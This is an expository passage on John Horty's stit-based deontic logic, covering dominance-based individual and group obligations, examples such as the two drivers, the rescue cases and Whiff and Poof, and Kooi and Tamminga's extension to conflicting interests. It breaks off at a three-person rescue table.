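# John Horty on what groups ought to do: group obligation and collective agency in stit logic

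## How Horty defines what one agent ought to do (1995–2001)

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Its standard systems deal with what ought to be the case. On the usual account, "It ought to be that nobody goes hungry" is true when nobody goes hungry in any ideal alternative to the actual situation. This does not specify who, if anyone, has to do something about hunger. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty set out a logic for sentences of the form "this agent ought to do that". He combined a theory of action from Nuel Belnap and others with a rule from decision theory for choosing under uncertainty, and he defined what an agent ought to do in a way that extends to groups.

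### Branching time and choice

Horty's theory of action represents time as a tree whose points are moments. The tree may branch toward the future but never toward the past, so each moment has one past and, usually, many possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree, representing one course that events may take, and several histories can pass through the same moment. The picture comes from Arthur Prior's tense logic, and Belnap and Richmond Thomason later championed it, as Paul McNamara notes in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*.

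Suppose a woman has 5 dollars and can bet it all on a coin toss. She ends with 10 dollars if she bets and wins, nothing if she bets and loses, and 5 dollars if she doesn't bet. Four histories pass through the moment of decision, because the coin can land either way whether or not she bets. "She will have 10 dollars" is true on one of these histories and false on the other three, which is why the theory evaluates a sentence as true or false at a moment and a history together.

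Her choice divides the four histories into two bundles, the two on which she gambles and the two on which she declines, and she can choose a bundle but not a single history within it. In this framework an action is such a bundle, the set of histories that remain possible once she has acted. Two conditions constrain how choices may divide histories, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) state both exactly in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*. First, if two histories part only at some later moment, no choice made now can separate them. Second, whatever actions the agents choose at the same moment, at least one history must be compatible with all of them. So no agent can take an option away from another who is acting at that moment.

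An agent sees to it that A, at a given moment and history, when A holds on every history in the bundle the agent has picked. Logicians abbreviate "sees to it that" as stit. The gambler sees to it that she gambles, but she never sees to it that she wins, even on the history where she does win, because her action left it possible that she would lose.

This standard is demanding. McNamara gives the case of someone who fires a gun and hits the victim, although a random gust of wind could have carried the bullet off course. No choice the shooter made guaranteed the hit, so by the definition the shooter did not see to it that the bullet struck anyone. McNamara thinks this excuses the shooter too easily. The definition is also too lax in one respect. Two and two make four on every history, so by the definition everybody always sees to it that two and two make four. In *The deliberative stit*, Horty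 and Belnap (1995) studied a stricter operator, which also requires that A be false on some other history through the moment. In the 2001 book Horty works mainly with the simpler operator, since each can be defined from the other.

### Why "ought to do" is not "ought to be"

With this much in hand it is tempting to think that duties need no further theory. "Anne ought to visit her aunt" could just mean "it ought to be that Anne visits her aunt". Philosophers associate this reduction with Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, and it had critics before Horty. Peter Geach argued that, since Fred dances with Ginger exactly when Ginger dances with Fred, the reduction would make it impossible for Fred to have a duty to dance with Ginger unless she had a duty to dance with him. Horty did not accept the argument. That the two dance together is one claim; that Fred sees to it that they dance is a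 different claim, and so is the claim that Ginger does. The sentences about what each of them sees to can differ in truth, so the corresponding oughts can differ as well. (McNamara finds the reply odd, because it takes two to tango and Fred can hardly guarantee a dance that Ginger is free to refuse.)

Horty's own objection to the reduction is based on the gamble. The value of each history is the number of dollars she ends up with, which is 10 or 0 on the two histories where she gambles and 5 on both histories where she declines. On the standard account, what ought to be is what holds on the best histories. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre 2017) gives the exact clause, which also covers cases with no best history: it ought to be that A if there is some history through the moment such that A holds on it and on every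 history worth at least as much. Here the best history is the one worth 10, and on that history she sees to it that she gambles. So it ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles, and by the reduction she ought to gamble.

Nothing in the story supports such a duty. The derivation does not depend on the odds, so the verdict would be the same if she had one chance in a million. Bartha (2002) finds this doubly strange in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*. The problem arises because the reduction ranks individual histories, but she can choose only between sets of histories, and the set containing the best history also contains the worst.

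McNamara points out that the example depends on the principle that if something ought to be, whatever it necessitates ought to be too. The agent wins only if she gambles, so if it ought to be that she wins, the principle implies that it ought to be that she gambles. Deontic logicians have long disputed this principle, and someone who rejects it could keep the reduction and look for another account of what ought to be. The example therefore refutes the reduction in combination with the best-histories account. This is still a substantial result, because that account was largely what had made the reduction attractive to logicians.

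### Comparing actions state by state

If agents choose between actions, a theory of what they ought to do needs to rank those actions. Horty bases this ranking on the values of histories. He gives each history a single number, which is the same for all agents and at every moment. Bartha objects to this assumption because it rules out conflict between individual and collective welfare. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, read it as the simplifying assumption that all the agents work toward a common goal.

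Numbers on histories lead at once to a comparison between sets of histories. A set Y is at least as good as a set X, written X ≤ Y, when every history in Y is worth at least as much as every history in X. Since actions are sets of histories, one could stop here and call one action better than another when its worst outcome is at least as good as the other's best (and the reverse does not hold). This turns out to be too strict. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10* (2019), a set of lecture notes on Horty's theory, explains why with a student who can study or slack while a course administrator decides, independently, whether the examiner will be tough or easy. The following values fit the story:

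| | Tough examiner | Easy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 5 | 9 |
| Slack | 2 | 7 |

Slacking under an easy examiner (7) is better than studying under a tough one (5), so neither set is at least as good as the other. But studying is better than slacking if the examiner is tough, and also if the examiner is easy. Since one of the two will set the exam, the student can conclude that studying is better. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and Horty's ranking of actions is a precise version of it.

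The cases the student reasons over are called states. A state for a given agent is one combination of actions by all the other agents or, formally, the set of histories left open when each of them has picked an action. The student therefore has two states, one for each decision the administrator might make. Let K and K′ be two actions open to the agent, and let K ∩ S be the histories in both K and the state S. K′ does at least as well as K when K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every state S. K′ dominates K when, in addition, K does not do at least as well as K′. In other words, one action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in some case. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give this definition. Pigozzi and van der Torre's survey omits the states and compares all outcomes at once, so under its definition the student would have no duty to study.

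Sure-thing reasoning goes wrong when the cases depend on the agent's action. The Bochum notes include a second student, for whom passing is worth 4 after studying and 6 after slacking, while failing is worth 0 after studying and 2 after slacking. If the cases are "pass" and "fail", slacking is better in both. But this comparison leaves out the fact that studying makes a pass more likely. With invented but reasonable probabilities of passing (80 percent after studying, 10 percent after slacking), the expected values are 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Other agents' simultaneous choices are safer to use as states than whatever else the agent is unsure about, because Horty assumes that the others would do the same thing whichever action the agent took.

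This scheme does not account for chance events. If a lottery assigned the examiner instead of an administrator, there would be no other agent and hence only one state. Every outcome of one action would then have to be compared with every outcome of the other, as in the overly strict comparison, and the student would no longer have a duty to study, even though the student's argument is as good as before. Horty knew that he had left nature out, and presented the identification of states with other agents' choices as a first approximation.

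### Optimal actions and the individual ought

An action is optimal when no other available action dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that A when each of the agent's optimal actions guarantees A.

In the examiner case, studying dominates slacking, so it is the only optimal action and the student ought to study. In the gamble, neither action dominates the other. If the coin falls by chance and nobody else is involved, there is only one state, in which gambling can lead to 10 or 0 and declining always leads to 5. Gambling is not at least as good as declining, because 0 is less than 5, and declining is not at least as good as gambling, because 5 is less than 10. If another person secretly places the coin at the moment she decides, there are two states, and gambling does better in one (10 against 5) and worse in the other (0 against 5). Both actions are therefore optimal in either version.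 One guarantees that she gambles and the other guarantees that she does not, so she has no duty to gamble and no duty to decline. That seems right for someone who knows nothing about the odds.

The definition would misfire if an agent could have no optimal actions at all. "Every optimal action guarantees A" would then be true for any A whatever, and the agent would have a duty to do everything, including impossible things. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite Horty's theorem that this cannot happen when an agent has finitely many actions to choose from. The reason is not hard to see. Start with any action. If some other action dominates it, move to that one, and repeat. Dominance is transitive, and no action dominates itself, so the process can never come back to an action it has left behind. With finitely many actions it must stop, and it can stop only at an action that nothing dominates. (Transitivity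 depends on the condition that every combination of simultaneous choices leaves some history open. Without it, K ∩ S could be empty, and an empty set would count as both at least as good and at least as bad as anything.)

It follows that "ought" implies "can". If an agent ought to see to it that A, then every optimal action guarantees A. Since there is at least one optimal action, the agent has an action available that guarantees A. It also follows that an agent's duties cannot contradict each other. If they did, an optimal action would have to guarantee both A and its negation, and both would be true in some history in that action, which is impossible.

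When an agent has infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal action. Suppose an agent may name any whole number, and the value of the history is the number named. Every choice is dominated by naming a larger number, so no action is optimal. Even so, it seems right that the agent ought to name a number above 1,000, and Horty's general definition gives that result. An agent ought to see to it that A when, for each action K that does not guarantee A, there is an action K′ such that K′ dominates K, K′ guarantees A, and every action that does at least as well as K′ also guarantees A. When choices are finite, this definition is equivalent to the one by optimal actions, and "ought" implies "can" on either.

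Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings of the principle that ought implies can. In the reading that follows from Horty's theory, "can" means that some choice now open to the agent guarantees what the agent ought to bring about. This is stronger than mere possibility, since an eclipse of the moon is possible but no one has a choice that guarantees one. It is still weaker than what many philosophers have wanted, because it does not require that the agent could fail. Every optimal action guarantees that two and two make four, so the agent ought to see to that too. Van Berkel and Lyon's stronger readings rule out such empty duties by requiring, for instance, that the outcome could turn out otherwise or that the agent has the power to prevent it.

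### Doing without probabilities

Horty deliberately leaves out probabilities. McNamara reports that Horty thought probabilities for outcomes, especially for other agents' choices, are often unavailable or even meaningless. The definition also leaves out what the agent knows. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) discusses a puzzle of Horty's in which someone has already hidden the coin before the bet. Under the definition, the agent ought to gamble because the only optimal action is the winning bet, even though she cannot tell which bet that is.

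McNamara's main complaint is that dominance produces too few duties. Suppose someone has promised to be at an appointment and can get there only by car. At each junction, another driver could choose to run the light and kill him. In that state, driving ends much worse than staying at home, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and on this account he has no duty to keep the appointment. Many everyday duties would disappear for the same reason, since other people can nearly always ruin what one is trying to do.

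This is a good objection to dominance as a complete account of duty. McNamara grants that Horty may well be right about what is reasonable for someone who has only the information in the model, but thinks that ordinary reasoning draws on something more, even where nobody has numerical probabilities. The duties the definition does recognise may still be correct. Any stronger rule that agrees with dominance wherever one action dominates another will keep them all and add others. In the appointment case, a rule that gave little weight to reckless drivers would restore the duty to go.

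## What a group ought to do, and why its members may not share the duty (2001)

Horty defines what a group ought to do almost exactly as he defines what an individual ought to do, but replaces the single agent's action with a combination of actions, one from each member. He counts any set of agents as a group, even if they have no organisation or shared aim, such as two strangers driving toward each other. In *Group Oughts*, a chapter of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Horty (2001) explores how the obligations of groups and subgroups are related, and how different forms of utilitarianism compare once groups have obligations too.

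### Acting as a group

If Ann can do two things and Ben can do three, the pair has six group actions, one for each combination of her choice and his. Formally, a group action is the set of histories that the members' choices jointly leave open. It always contains at least one history, since simultaneous choices by different agents are compatible. A group sees to it that A when its members' choices together guarantee A, whatever outsiders do.

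A group can therefore do things that none of its members does. Sergot (2021) describes a bomb that goes off only if two people push their buttons at the same time. When both push, the pair sees to it that the bomb explodes, but neither person does, because the bomb would not have gone off if the other had not pushed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz found this puzzling, because a true conjunction ordinarily has true conjuncts, and "Ann and Ben see to it that the bomb explodes" looks like a conjunction. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, remove the puzzle by translating the sentence into a logic modelled on Horty's, where it is a single claim about the pair's combined action rather than a conjunction.

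If Ann and Ben guarantee the explosion, then in this sense of group agency so does every larger group that includes them, even the group of Ann, Ben and a man asleep in the next room. That sounds wrong, and Belnap and Perloff (1993) dealt with it in *In the realm of agents* by distinguishing plain from strict joint agency. The members of a group are plain agents of a result if they guarantee it without outside help, and strict agents if every member's part is also essential. Ann, Ben and the sleeper together are plain agents of the explosion, but only Ann and Ben are strict ones.

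In Sergot's account of strict agency, a group strictly sees to it that A when it guarantees A and no smaller part of it does. Anyone who belongs to at least one such group is a contributor, and everyone else is a mere bystander. Suppose a second bomb needs only one button, and both people push. Each alone guarantees the explosion, so the pair does not strictly see to it that the bomb explodes, although both people are contributors.

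Horty's group ought uses plain agency. When a group ought to bring something about, some of its members may have nothing to contribute.

### Two drivers on a one-lane road

Horty ranks group actions by dominance, as he ranked individual ones, except that the states are the combined choices of everyone outside the group. A group ought to see to it that A when every optimal group action guarantees A. If the group includes everyone, there are no outsiders and so only one state, which means the ranking compares the outcomes of the joint actions directly.

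In one of Horty's examples, two drivers are heading toward each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each must either swerve or stay on the road. They collide if both stay, and also if both swerve, because they can swerve in only one direction. Histories with a collision have value 0, and those without have value 1.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver stays |
|---|---|---|
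| First driver swerves | 0 | 1 |
| First driver stays | 1 | 0 |

For each driver, swerving is better if the other stays and worse if the other swerves. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal, and neither driver has a duty to swerve or a duty to stay. The pair has four joint actions, and the two optimal ones are those in which exactly one driver swerves. So the pair ought to see to it that exactly one of them swerves. Neither driver has this duty individually, because agents can do whatever they ought to do, and neither driver can guarantee that exactly one swerves. The pair also has no duty about which of them swerves. Tamminga and Hindriks credit Horty with a model of the same form, which they use to prove that its members need not share a group's obligation.

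Some philosophers have resisted this gap on logical grounds. Holly Lawford-Smith treated the inference from "Ann and Ben together ought to do it" to "Ann ought to do it and Ben ought to do it" as an instance of the general principle that an ought distributes over a conjunction, and she questioned the principle because the inference is bad. Tamminga and Hindriks show that the principle still holds. If an agent ought to see to it that both A and B are true, then the agent ought to see to it that A is true and ought to see to it that B is true. The drivers' case is not a counterexample, because "together" joins two agents rather than two things to be done.

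Horty introduced the drivers to contrast two kinds of individual ought. The dominance ought depends on how the agent's actions compare across everything the others might do, while the orthodox ought depends only on which actions are best given what the others actually do. In the orthodox sense, the first driver ought to swerve if the second stays, and ought to stay if the second swerves. The orthodox ought can therefore differ between histories through the same moment, but the dominance ought is the same on all of them.

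This bears on moral luck, the way factors outside people's control affect how their actions are judged morally. If both drivers stayed on the road and collided, one of them, recovering in hospital, might say that he ought to have swerved. In the orthodox sense he is right. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe this ought as looking back and the dominance ought as looking forward. The driver may regret his choice, but he is not to blame for it, because at the time either choice could have led to a collision. McNamara suggests that the distinction may explain why people waver about such cases.

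The orthodox ought is hard to use as advice to both drivers at once. If both stay, each can truly say afterward "I ought to have swerved", but they would also have collided if both had swerved. Each claim is true only with the other driver's choice held fixed. For the pair, the two kinds of ought agree because there are no outsiders whose actions the orthodox ought would hold fixed.

### A rescue that either person can make

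Obligations can also fail to pass from member to group. In a case from Tamminga and Hindriks, a person is drowning, and Angela and Bob can each save him alone, Angela by swimming out and Bob by taking a boat. The outcome is worth 1 if at least one of them goes and 0 if neither does.

Angela's swimming saves a life if Bob does not go and makes no difference if he does. Swimming therefore dominates staying on the beach, so Angela ought to swim. By the same reasoning, Bob ought to take the boat. But the pair has three optimal joint actions, because it is just as good for one of them to go as for both. The pair ought to see to it that at least one goes, but it has no duty to see to it that Angela goes, even though Angela herself has that duty. Tamminga and Hindriks again take the model from Horty.

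Whenever Angela sees to it that she swims, the pair also sees to it that she swims, since plain agency extends to larger groups. But the pair doesn't share her obligation, because it has more ways of achieving the best result, including some in which she does nothing.

A small change to this case removes the individual duties. Suppose a second rescuer runs a needless risk, so that the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one goes, 3 if both go and 0 if neither does. Angela does better to stay if Bob goes (4 against 3), and better to swim if he does not (4 against 0). Neither action dominates the other, so by the dominance definition neither Angela nor Bob has a duty to go. As a group, they still have a duty to see to it that exactly one of them goes. It is hard to believe that a small risk to the second rescuer frees both from any individual duty while someone drowns, so McNamara's complaint that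 dominance yields too few duties has some force here.

### Why a group and its subgroup never contradict each other

Duties may not pass from a group to its subgroups or the other way, but a group and its subgroup can never have contradictory duties. If the subgroup ought to see to it that A, it cannot be that the whole group ought to see to it that not A. Tamminga and Hindriks prove this for agents with finitely many actions, using a replacement as the main step.

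Suppose there were such a contradiction. Take any optimal action of the whole group and split it into the subgroup's part and the remaining members' part. If the subgroup's part is not optimal for the subgroup, replace it with an optimal subgroup action that dominates it, which always exists when there are finitely many actions. The new subgroup action does at least as well as the old one whatever anybody outside the subgroup does. This includes every case in which the remaining members keep to their original part, whatever people outside the whole group do. So the new group action is at least as good as the optimal one it replaced, and must itself be optimal.

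The group action guarantees that A is false because it is optimal for the whole group, and it also guarantees that A is true because the subgroup's part in it is optimal for the subgroup. A would then be both true and false in any history in the group action. There is always at least one such history, so the supposition is impossible.

The proof is shorter for groups with no members in common, and Tamminga and Hindriks take it from Horty. If each group performs one of its optimal actions, the two actions are compatible, so some history would again make A both true and false. Neither argument covers groups that only partly overlap, and such groups can have contradictory obligations.

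Both proofs compare obligations at a single moment and rank outcomes by a single standard. They are also consistent with a group violating its duty while its members do nothing wrong. If two drivers both swerve, for example, each has chosen an optimal action and violated no individual duty, but the pair has violated its duty.

### Whiff and Poof

Ethicists had already asked whether a group acts rightly whenever each of its members does. According to McNamara, Richard Brandt raised the question, Allan Gibbard and Jordan Howard Sobel explored it, and Donald Regan made it famous. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other's choice.

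| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Regan tests the usual form of act utilitarianism, on which an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences, given the circumstances. Those circumstances include what everyone else does, so this is the orthodox standard in Horty's sense. If both agents push, the outcome is worth 10, and both act rightly because either one would have reduced it to 0 by not pushing. If neither pushes, the outcome is worth 6, and both still act rightly because either one would have reduced it to 0 by pushing alone. In this second case everyone satisfies act utilitarianism, but the outcome is 4 units below the best.

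J. L. Mackie had argued about a similar case that rational, well-meaning agents who knew the facts would reach the best outcome. Regan replies that this may be obvious, but it does not follow from act utilitarianism. If Poof does not push, Whiff's right act is not to push, even if it was reasonable to expect that Poof would. Regan also has a counterexample to the argument that Whiff and Poof, being in the same position, must have the same duty, and that if they are to do the same thing they should both push. In this second case, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, like the rescue with a needless risk. The two agents then both satisfy act utilitarianism only if they act differently.

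The dominance standard is weaker still. In the original case, pushing is better for Whiff if Poof pushes and worse if Poof does not, so neither of Whiff's actions dominates the other. The same is true for Poof, so both act rightly by dominance whatever they do.

| | Value | Both members right by dominance | Both members right by the orthodox standard | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both push | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
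| Neither pushes | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only one pushes | 0 | Yes | No | No |

McNamara connects Derek Parfit and Torbjörn Tännsjö with the question of whether a member of a group ought to do something whenever the group cannot achieve what it ought to unless that member does it. The case also shows that, by the dominance definition, the answer is no. Whiff and Poof together ought to see to it that both push, which is impossible unless Whiff pushes, but Whiff has no duty to push.

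Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, applies Horty's theory to a more realistic example with the same structure, which comes from Felix Pinkert. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite sides of a river. Each factory employs 100 workers, and waste from either would destroy a fishing community of 100 people. If only one factory produces cleanly, it cannot compete and its workers lose their livelihoods. Counting livelihoods, the outcome is worth 300 if both produce cleanly, 200 if both pollute and 100 if only one pollutes. The pair ought to produce cleanly, but by dominance neither owner has a duty to do so.

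Pinkert adds that each owner would pollute even if the other did not. Given that Ben will pollute, standard consequentialism implies that Ann ought to pollute too, since cleaning up alone would reduce the outcome's value from 200 to 100. The orthodox ought gives the same result. The dominance ought gives her no duty either way, because it leaves Ben's choice open. Neither definition therefore supports the view that Ann wrongs the fishing community.

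Nair argues that if a group can bring about a uniquely best history, its members can never rule it out merely by doing what they individually ought to do. Each member's part in that history is an optimal action, because any alternative does worse in the state where the others play their parts, and so no alternative dominates it. But the members may all do their individual duty and still fall well short of securing the best history.

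### From right group acts to right individual acts

Bartha reports Horty's proof that if a group's action is orthodox-optimal, each member's action is too. If a member could have done better given what everybody else did, then the group could have done better given what the outsiders did, by changing only that member's action. This would contradict the assumption that the group's action was optimal. The converse fails in the case where neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each one's action is orthodox-optimal because neither could improve the outcome by changing alone, but the pair's action is not, because they could improve it by both pushing.

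Under the dominance standard, even the direction that held under the orthodox standard fails. In the original rescue case, it is optimal for the pair that Bob goes and Angela stays on the beach, yet her staying is not an optimal individual action. The difference may explain an ambiguity in Regan. He held that when a group produces the best consequences, so do all its subgroups, and he treated this as equivalent to saying that groups do not conflict with their subgroups. Tamminga and Hindriks find that the corresponding claims about dominance oughts are not equivalent, because a group's duties never contradict those of its subgroups, but a subgroup need not inherit the group's duties. Regan was concerned with what is best given what others actually do, and in that sense his first claim stands. McNamara notes that Horty found certain related arguments by Regan and Frank Jackson sound under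 the orthodox theory but unsound under the dominance theory.

The orthodox result also illustrates Bartha's objection to giving each history a single value for all agents, because the result appears to rule out a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. The best joint action may be for both to stay silent, even though staying silent is not best for either prisoner individually.

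### Act and rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians have a more direct answer to Whiff and Poof. They hold, roughly, that each agent should do their part in a pattern of behaviour that would be best for everyone to follow, so Whiff and Poof should both push. The drawback is that Whiff ought to push even if Poof does not, which produces 0 when not pushing would have produced 6. Regan thinks the dispute between act and rule utilitarians rests on two intuitions. One is that individuals should do the best they can in their actual circumstances, and the other is that universal compliance with a moral theory should produce the best outcome possible.

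Horty formulated a version of rule utilitarianism in his framework and compared it with act utilitarianism. According to Bartha, Horty showed that plausible versions of the two theories sometimes disagree about which actions are right, but that whenever each theory classifies some action as right, there is at least one action that both classify as right.

The rescue shows how this can happen. If a rule utilitarian counts an action as right when it belongs to some optimal joint action of everybody, Angela may stay on the beach, because Bob going alone is one of the best joint actions. Dominance act utilitarianism requires her to swim. Both theories permit her to swim, however, and with finitely many actions, the replacement step used for groups and subgroups shows that such an overlap always exists. If one agent's part in an optimal joint action of everybody is not individually optimal, replacing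 it with an optimal action that dominates it keeps the joint action optimal, so the new part is right by both theories.

An action that both theories permit may still lead to disaster if others choose badly. For each driver, swerving and staying are both individually optimal, and each is part of an optimal joint action. If both drivers swerve, they collide, even though each has acted rightly according to both theories. When several joint actions are optimal, the agents need some way to settle on one, such as a shared plan.

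Regan wants a moral theory to be adaptable, meaning that the agents who satisfy it, however many they are, together produce the best consequences possible given how everyone else behaves. He proves that no theory can be adaptable if it merely requires each agent to perform an act of a certain description. The example of Whiff and Poof shows why, provided that the theory always permits at least one act. Suppose Poof does not push. An adaptable theory cannot permit Whiff to push, because whether or not Poof also satisfies the theory, those who satisfy it would produce less than they could have. So it must permit Whiff not to push. Likewise, it must permit Poof not to push when Whiff does not. If neither pushes, then both satisfy the theory, but together they produce only 6 when they could have produced 10.

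Regan's own proposal, co-operative utilitarianism, requires more of each agent than performing an act. Each agent must first find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given what people outside it do. Nair recommends working out how Regan's argument applies in a system like Horty's. Both of Horty's individual oughts, the orthodox and the dominance version, evaluate only actions, so the argument from Whiff and Poof applies to them as well.

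## Moral conflicts between groups with different interests (2002–2013)

Horty gives each history one value for all agents, so although Whiff and Poof may miss the outcome worth 10, neither would gain by missing it. For this reason, Paul Bartha concluded in his 2002 review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* that the theory could not accommodate the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thought a single value would be justified only within a utilitarian theory.

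Bartha also noticed that Horty's gambling example ranks outcomes only by the interests of the gambler, for whom winning 10 dollars is best. Her gain is the bookie's loss, so if the bookie's money counts equally, all the outcomes are equally good and the example fails. (Bartha suggested repairing it with a decision about research that might bring everyone cheap energy or might end in nuclear disaster.) His remedy was to let the ranking of histories vary between agents and groups, and to replace numbers with preferences that may leave some histories unranked against each other. He expected this to open the framework to contractarian theories, which base morality on what people with different interests could agree to.

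### Whose interest an obligation serves

Much of what Bartha found missing was in place by 2006, when Kooi and Tamminga, in *Conflicting Obligations in Multi-agent Deontic Logic*, let each agent value outcomes differently. Their paper appeared in the workshop proceedings *Deontic Logic and Artificial Normative Systems*, edited by Goble and Meyer (2006). Obligations in this logic have the form "in the interest of group F, group G ought to see to it that A". An obligation is egoistic if an agent ought to do something in her own interest, altruistic if she ought to do it in someone else's, and utilitarian if she ought to do it in everybody's.

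To keep things simple, Kooi and Tamminga leave out branching time and consider a single moment with a set of possible outcomes. Each agent a has a utility U_a(w) for each outcome w, and a group's utility is the average of its members' utilities:

U_F(w) = (the sum of U_a(w) over all members a of F) ÷ (the number of members of F)

The rest follows Horty's definitions of dominance and group obligation, with U_F in place of his single value.

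Averaging presupposes that one person's utility can be compared with another's, and it ignores how utility is distributed, so 4 for one person and 0 for the other counts the same as 2 for each. Kooi and Tamminga chose averaging for simplicity and left open who belongs to the moral community. They even allow an empty interest group, in which case every outcome has value 0, all actions are optimal, and nobody has a duty to bring about anything except what is bound to happen anyway.

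If all agents value the outcomes alike, the choice of non-empty group F makes no difference, and the operator reduces to Horty's. If they disagree, each choice of F still gives a single ranking of outcomes, so Horty's results about groups and subgroups hold for that F, and any new results must come from comparing the interests of two different groups.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The police question two suspects, Carla and Dora, separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by confessing. Carla's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

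| | Dora cooperates | Dora defects |
|---|---|---|
| Carla cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Carla defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kooi and Tamminga use payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but the verdicts are the same. What Carla ought to do depends on whose payoffs she goes by:

| Interest served | Value if Dora cooperates (Carla cooperates / defects) | Value if Dora defects (Carla cooperates / defects) | Carla ought to |
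|---|---|---|---|
| Carla's | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 | defect |
| Dora's | 2 / 0 | 3 / 1 | cooperate |
| The pair's | 2 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1 | cooperate |

Dora's position is the same. So in the pair's interest, each ought to cooperate, and the pair ought to see to it that both do, since 2 is the highest average available. Neither individually ought to see to it that both cooperate, because neither controls the other's choice.

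The Horty result that seemed to Bartha to rule out the dilemma still holds if the same interest is used to rank both the pair's actions and Carla's. Mutual cooperation is best for the pair, and if Dora cooperates, it is also best for the pair that Carla does. The dilemma appears when one ranks the pair's actions by the pair's interest and Carla's actions by her own.

What the players ought to do in the pair's interest depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If a player who defects alone gets 5 instead of 3, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the average when exactly one defects is now 2.5, which is more than the average of 2 when both cooperate. In the pair's interest, the pair then ought to see to it that exactly one of them defects. If instead a player who cooperates alone gets −2 rather than 0, the averages are 2 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one does and 1 if neither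 does, which is the pattern of Whiff and Poof. The pair ought to cooperate, but neither player has an individual duty to, even in the pair's interest.

Kooi and Tamminga don't claim to have solved the dilemma, and their logic doesn't determine whether Carla should follow her own interest or the pair's. A reader may also doubt that "Carla ought to defect in her own interest" expresses a moral obligation rather than advice about what is good for her. Such a reader could accept all the mathematics and describe Carla's predicament as a conflict between morality and prudence.

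### When obligations can conflict

Kooi and Tamminga (2008), in *Moral conflicts between groups of agents*, investigate when two obligations can be impossible to fulfil together. They consider one or two acting groups and one or two moral codes, where a moral code is the interest of a particular group, and prove necessary and sufficient conditions for conflict to be possible. Written out case by case, their definitions give the following results:

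| Acting groups | Same moral code | Two different moral codes |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Never | Possible |
| Two groups with no common member | Never | Never |
| One group inside the other | Never | Possible |
| Two groups that partly overlap | Possible | Possible |

"Possible" means that groups related in this way conflict in some situations but not all. The table omits empty groups, which never have conflicting obligations.

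A single group's duties under a single code cannot conflict, for the same reason that one agent's duties cannot conflict in Horty's theory. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, either rescue is optimal in the interest of the two swimmers together, so the lifeguard ought to save one of them but has no duty to save either one in particular. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas would say the lifeguard has both duties, but the definition rules this out. A conflict does arise under two codes, because the lifeguard ought to save the first swimmer in the first swimmer's interest and the second swimmer in the second swimmer's interest.

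Groups with no common member can never conflict. If one group were obliged to see to it that A and the other that not-A, both could fulfil their obligations at once, and A would then be both true and false. This argument does not depend on the values of outcomes, so it also holds when the two groups' obligations come from different moral codes.

Even bitter rivals never face a moral conflict. Suppose two collectors bid for the same painting, and each could outbid the other. They can't both get it, but neither can guarantee getting it, so neither has an obligation, in her own interest, to see to it that she gets it, and there are no obligations to conflict. On a weaker reading of "ought implies can", which required only a fair chance of success, both collectors would have this obligation, and their obligations would conflict.

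When one group is part of another, the proof that their obligations are consistent replaces the subgroup's part in a joint action with a better one. This works only if "better" means the same for both groups, which it may not when their obligations come from different codes. For example, Carla and Dora ought, in the pair's interest, to see to it that both cooperate, but Carla ought, in her own interest, to defect and so to see to it that they don't both cooperate.

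Obligations based on different groups' interests can conflict even when the acting groups share only one member. Suppose Carla belongs to both acting groups, and the outcome depends only on whether she pushes a button. If she does, she gains 1 unit and Dora loses 3, so pushing is worth 1 in Carla's interest and −1 on average in the interest of the pair. In Carla's interest, every group that includes her ought to see to it that she pushes, but in the pair's interest, every such group ought to see to it that she does not.

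### Three people and one rescue

The remaining case is the most surprising, because the two groups want the same thing. Kooi and Tamminga prove that two groups can conflict under a single code exactly when they share a member and each also has a member that the other lacks, which requires at least three agents. To show that such a conflict can occur, they construct a model in which three agents have two choices each. Of the eight possible outcomes, four are worth 1 and four are worth 0.

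A story from Tamminga and Hindriks fits this model. Someone is drowning far off the coast. Angela is an excellent swimmer and Bob a moderate one, and together they can swim out and bring the person back. Charlotte swims poorly, but only she can operate the motor dinghy moored nearby. If Bob goes with her, he can jump in and help her pull the person aboard. The outcome is worth 1 if the person survives.

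| | Bob swims out | Bob joins the dinghy |
|---|---|---|
| Angela swims, Charlotte takes the dinghy | 1 | 1 |
| Angela swims, Charlotte stays ashore | 1 | 0 |
| Angela stays ashore, Charlotte takes the dinghy | 0 | 1 |
| Angela and Charlotte both stay ashore | 0 | 0 |

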